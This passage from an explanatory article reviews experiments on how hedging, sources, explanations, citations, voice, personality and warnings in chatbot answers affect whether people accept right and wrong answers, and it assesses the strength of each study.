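The AI without hedges made people less accurate, probably because they stopped looking things up. People without AI reported searching the web for 93 percent of the questions, compared with 19 percent for those who saw unhedged answers. First-person hedging undid most of the damage. The published averages imply that people accepted about 52 percent of wrong answers with it and 67 percent without it, while they accepted at least 95 percent of right answers either way. (These figures are approximate, because the averages are estimates from a statistical model.)

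The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people searched the web for 34 percent of the questions with hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. Even an uninformative hedge can therefore protect people if they have a better source to check.

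Impersonal hedging didn't significantly change agreement or accuracy compared with the unhedged AI. A likely reason is that "I'm not sure" describes the system's own knowledge, so it casts doubt on all its answers, whereas "There is uncertainty" could describe the state of medical research, and an AI that mentions this may seem well informed. The trust ratings and agreement rates fit this explanation. People in the impersonal group agreed with 85 percent of the unhedged answers and 71 percent of the hedged ones, as if they applied each hedge to one answer only. In the first-person group, the rates were closer, at 80 and 73 percent. But the two hedged groups didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, so this is only weak evidence that first-person wording works better.

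Hedging may also encourage people to open the AI's own sources. In a pilot study with six people, participants opened the source for 70 percent of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30 percent of the others (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*). Six people are too few to give a reliable estimate of the difference.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

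In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations and sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They asked 308 Americans eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an imaginary chatbot that was right half the time. Some answers were a single sentence, while others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. People could open the links and write a follow-up question, but they got no reply.

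| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Wrote a question when right | Wrote a question when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 71% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 34% | 47% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 13% | 26% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only one sentence. This was because Kim and colleagues had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's mistakes often matched what people already believed.

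Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, so they didn't clearly help people tell the two apart. Sources did help, reducing acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and, if anything, slightly raising acceptance of right ones.

The links in this experiment were unusually good, since all were real and relevant and most of the information in them was accurate. Even so, 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. As with the optional verification button, people who chose to open a source may have differed from the rest. Among everyone who got sources, accuracy on Theta's wrong answers rose from 19.5 to about 27 percent, a real but modest improvement.

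Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began by agreeing that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million, so anyone could have found the mistake by dividing one number by the other. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions seem to have made some people more skeptical, but most still accepted the answer. This comparison is less reliable than the others because only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions might have differed from the rest in other ways.

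Whether a chatbot should give an explanation as well as sources depends on how often it is right. People caught the most mistakes with sources alone, but they accepted more right answers when they got both. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would answer more questions correctly with both whenever the chatbot was right more than about 57 percent of the time. If it was right 95 percent of the time, they would get 77 percent of questions right with both and 71 percent with sources alone. But they would also accept more of its mistakes, which matters most when a mistake could do serious harm.

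### Irrelevant citations

If people seldom open sources, a chatbot could gain their trust with links that don't support its answers. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment that tested this. Visitors to a website asked GPT-4 any question they liked and got an answer of up to three sentences with zero, one or five citations. Some visitors got links from a search for their own question, while others got links chosen at random from earlier visitors' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might have come with a link about cooking.

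Sohn and colleagues, summarising this and related work, report that citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant, but that people who check such citations trust the answer much less. Like a confident tone, an unopened citation therefore makes an answer more believable whether or not the answer is right. The lower trust among people who checked probably reflects what they found, but some may have checked because they were already suspicious.

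The pilot study by Sohn and colleagues also compared relevant and irrelevant sources. After opening a source, people adopted 58 percent of answers when it was relevant and 16 percent when it was not. The other published figures imply that when people hadn't opened the source, they adopted 62 percent of answers when it was relevant and 99 percent when it was not. People had little way of knowing whether an unopened source was relevant, so something other than the sources must have influenced these results, which makes them weaker evidence that opening sources helps.

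Even a relevant source can be wrong, as websites often were in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

### Showing the evidence for each claim

When a citation points to a whole article, the reader has to find the relevant passage. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source documents. It also marks claims that have no match and lists relevant points that the answer left out.

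The researchers tested PaperTrail on 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two drafts of about 300 words that an AI had written about research papers on Mars exploration. They edited one with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler tool that showed the passage behind each highlighted sentence. With both tools, they could ask a chatbot questions about the papers.

| | Simpler tool | PaperTrail |
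| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a small to medium effect, but reliance didn't change significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how little people edited the draft:

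reliance = 1 − (words changed ÷ words in the longer version)

An average of 0.75 means that people left about three-quarters of the words unchanged, not counting common words such as "the". People who trusted the AI more also edited less when they used the simpler tool (a correlation of 0.57), but there was almost no such link with PaperTrail (0.06).

Martin-Boyle and colleagues think participants lacked the time and energy to act on their doubts. The researchers had suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task, and the system was slow. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another didn't believe everything in the AI's answers but thought they were "close enough to complete the task at hand". This fits the cost-benefit view, since someone with nothing at stake in a paper about Mars has little reason to rewrite a passable draft.

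But the measure of reliance can't show whether people accepted mistakes. Someone who checks every claim, finds them all correct and changes nothing gets the highest possible score. One participant did something like this, asking the chatbot questions to verify its answers and making no edits. Someone who rewrites the whole draft in their own style gets a low score, even if they keep all its errors.

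The drop in trust is also hard to interpret. People may have trusted the AI less because PaperTrail revealed gaps in its answers, but irritation with a cluttered screen may also have contributed. Participants found PaperTrail harder to use, and those who found either tool harder to use tended to trust the AI less. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, some because delays had stopped them from engaging with the information. The study reasonably supports the claim that detailed evidence can make experts warier, but it doesn't show whether they became better at spotting errors.

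### A voice, the word "I" and a personality

Chatbots can also seem authoritative because of how human they appear. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,165 Americans clicked through 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. A simulated chatbot answered in text, and some participants also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

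People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, even though everyone saw the same text. But the voice didn't affect how trustworthy people found the system overall or how likely they thought they were to check its answers elsewhere.

Using the word "I" made the chatbot's answers about medication seem more accurate and its answers about careers seem less accurate. Sundar's theory suggests roughly the opposite, that a human-like manner should increase trust in personal advice and reduce it on factual matters. But "I" didn't make the chatbot seem more human, so this wasn't a good test of the theory. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because there were five topics and several ratings to compare.

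In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, a study of chatbot searches, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) tested a wider range of manners. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite three answers in the style of someone high or low in a personality trait, without changing the facts. The answers covered sights in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. Each of the 190 participants saw screenshots of chatbots that differed in one trait, and rated the information from 1 to 7.

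| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Openness | 4.87 | 5.06 |

All of these differences were significant except the one for openness. The difference for conscientiousness was the largest, but the conscientious and careless chatbots didn't really give the same facts. The conscientious one's answers averaged 208 words, and its recipe gave exact quantities and times. The careless one's averaged 141 words, and its recipe said to boil spaghetti until "it's not crunchy". People were probably right to prefer the more careful recipe, especially since completeness was one of the qualities they rated.

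The result for agreeableness comes closer to isolating the effect of manner, and it fits the finding by Yazan and colleagues that people agreed more with a chatbot's wrong answers when it was warm. But the disagreeable chatbot was dismissive, so the difference may come more from rudeness lowering credibility than from kindness raising it. None of the answers contained deliberate mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot's personality affects people's ability to spot mistakes.

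The neurotic chatbot expressed worry about each step of the recipe and added questions such as "right?". Byeon and colleagues recommend that designers avoid such signs of uncertainty to maintain credibility. This is reasonable for a spaghetti recipe, but when a chatbot may have got a medical question wrong, following the advice would remove the kind of signal that led people to search the web.

### General warnings

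Many chatbots display a warning, such as ChatGPT's reminder that it can make mistakes. The researchers who compared a chatbot with a scientist on sunscreen had first tested such a warning on 508 people in Germany. Everyone read the same accurate chat about nanoparticles, but half were told beforehand that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality.

The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. People's general attitude to chatbots was much more closely related to their ratings than the warning was.

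Many participants may not have taken in the warning, since 55 percent failed a question about what they had been told, but the results were much the same without them. The warning was also very general, and a warning that appears with every answer can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only by prompting them to check. The experiment included no mistakes for people to find and measured only their ratings, so it doesn't show whether a warning would lead them to check.

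Other evidence on warnings is mixed. In the experiment with false health advice, a small warning icon didn't make the ginger claim less credible. However, Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite research in which simple warnings that stayed on the screen affected reliance. Perhaps people find it harder to ignore a doubt about one particular answer than a notice they have seen many times.

### Whether signs of authority discourage questions

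Explanations and sources both made people much less likely to want to ask Theta a question. When its answer was right, 71 percent of people wrote a question after a single sentence, but only 13 percent did after an explanation with sources. This is not necessarily bad, because many people who get a one-sentence answer probably just want to know why, and an explanation tells them. But when the answer was wrong, the share who wrote a question also fell, from 65 to 26 percent.

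With sources alone, people at least asked about wrong answers more often than right ones, writing questions about 47 percent of the wrong answers and 34 percent of the right ones. With an explanation alone, they asked about 28 percent of each. Presumably some people read a source, found that it contradicted Theta's answer and wanted to know why.

People can also challenge an answer by opening its source, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because it conflicted with the links. This is a good reply to the worry that sources discourage questions, provided that the links are relevant and people open them. It doesn't apply to answers that mention experts or research without a link.

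The experiment with Theta suggests that good sources help people reject more mistakes than the questions they stop asking would have. For every 100 wrong answers, adding sources to a one-sentence answer led people to write about 18 fewer questions but reject 10 more answers. The lost questions would have helped more than the sources only if over half of them had led someone to reject a mistake. That seems unlikely, because models corrected only 9 to 23 percent of their wrong answers when Saadat and Nemzer asked them "Are you sure?" Adding an explanation, by contrast, led people to write about 38 fewer questions and accept about five more wrong answers.

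Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues observed 16 people using the real ChatGPT and found that questioning it changed people's confidence more often than their answers. Each person answered three questions with ChatGPT's help, then tried again using follow-up requests such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". People kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, and in the other three they replaced a wrong answer with a right one. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight.

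Across both rounds, people gave a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one. They checked sources in seven cases and used other methods in the other four, such as asking repeatedly about the same fact. ChatGPT usually gave no sources unless someone asked, and gave them more often in the second round, after participants had seen examples of requests for them. One participant was working out how many grains of rice would go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer at first but noticed the mistake after checking the sources.
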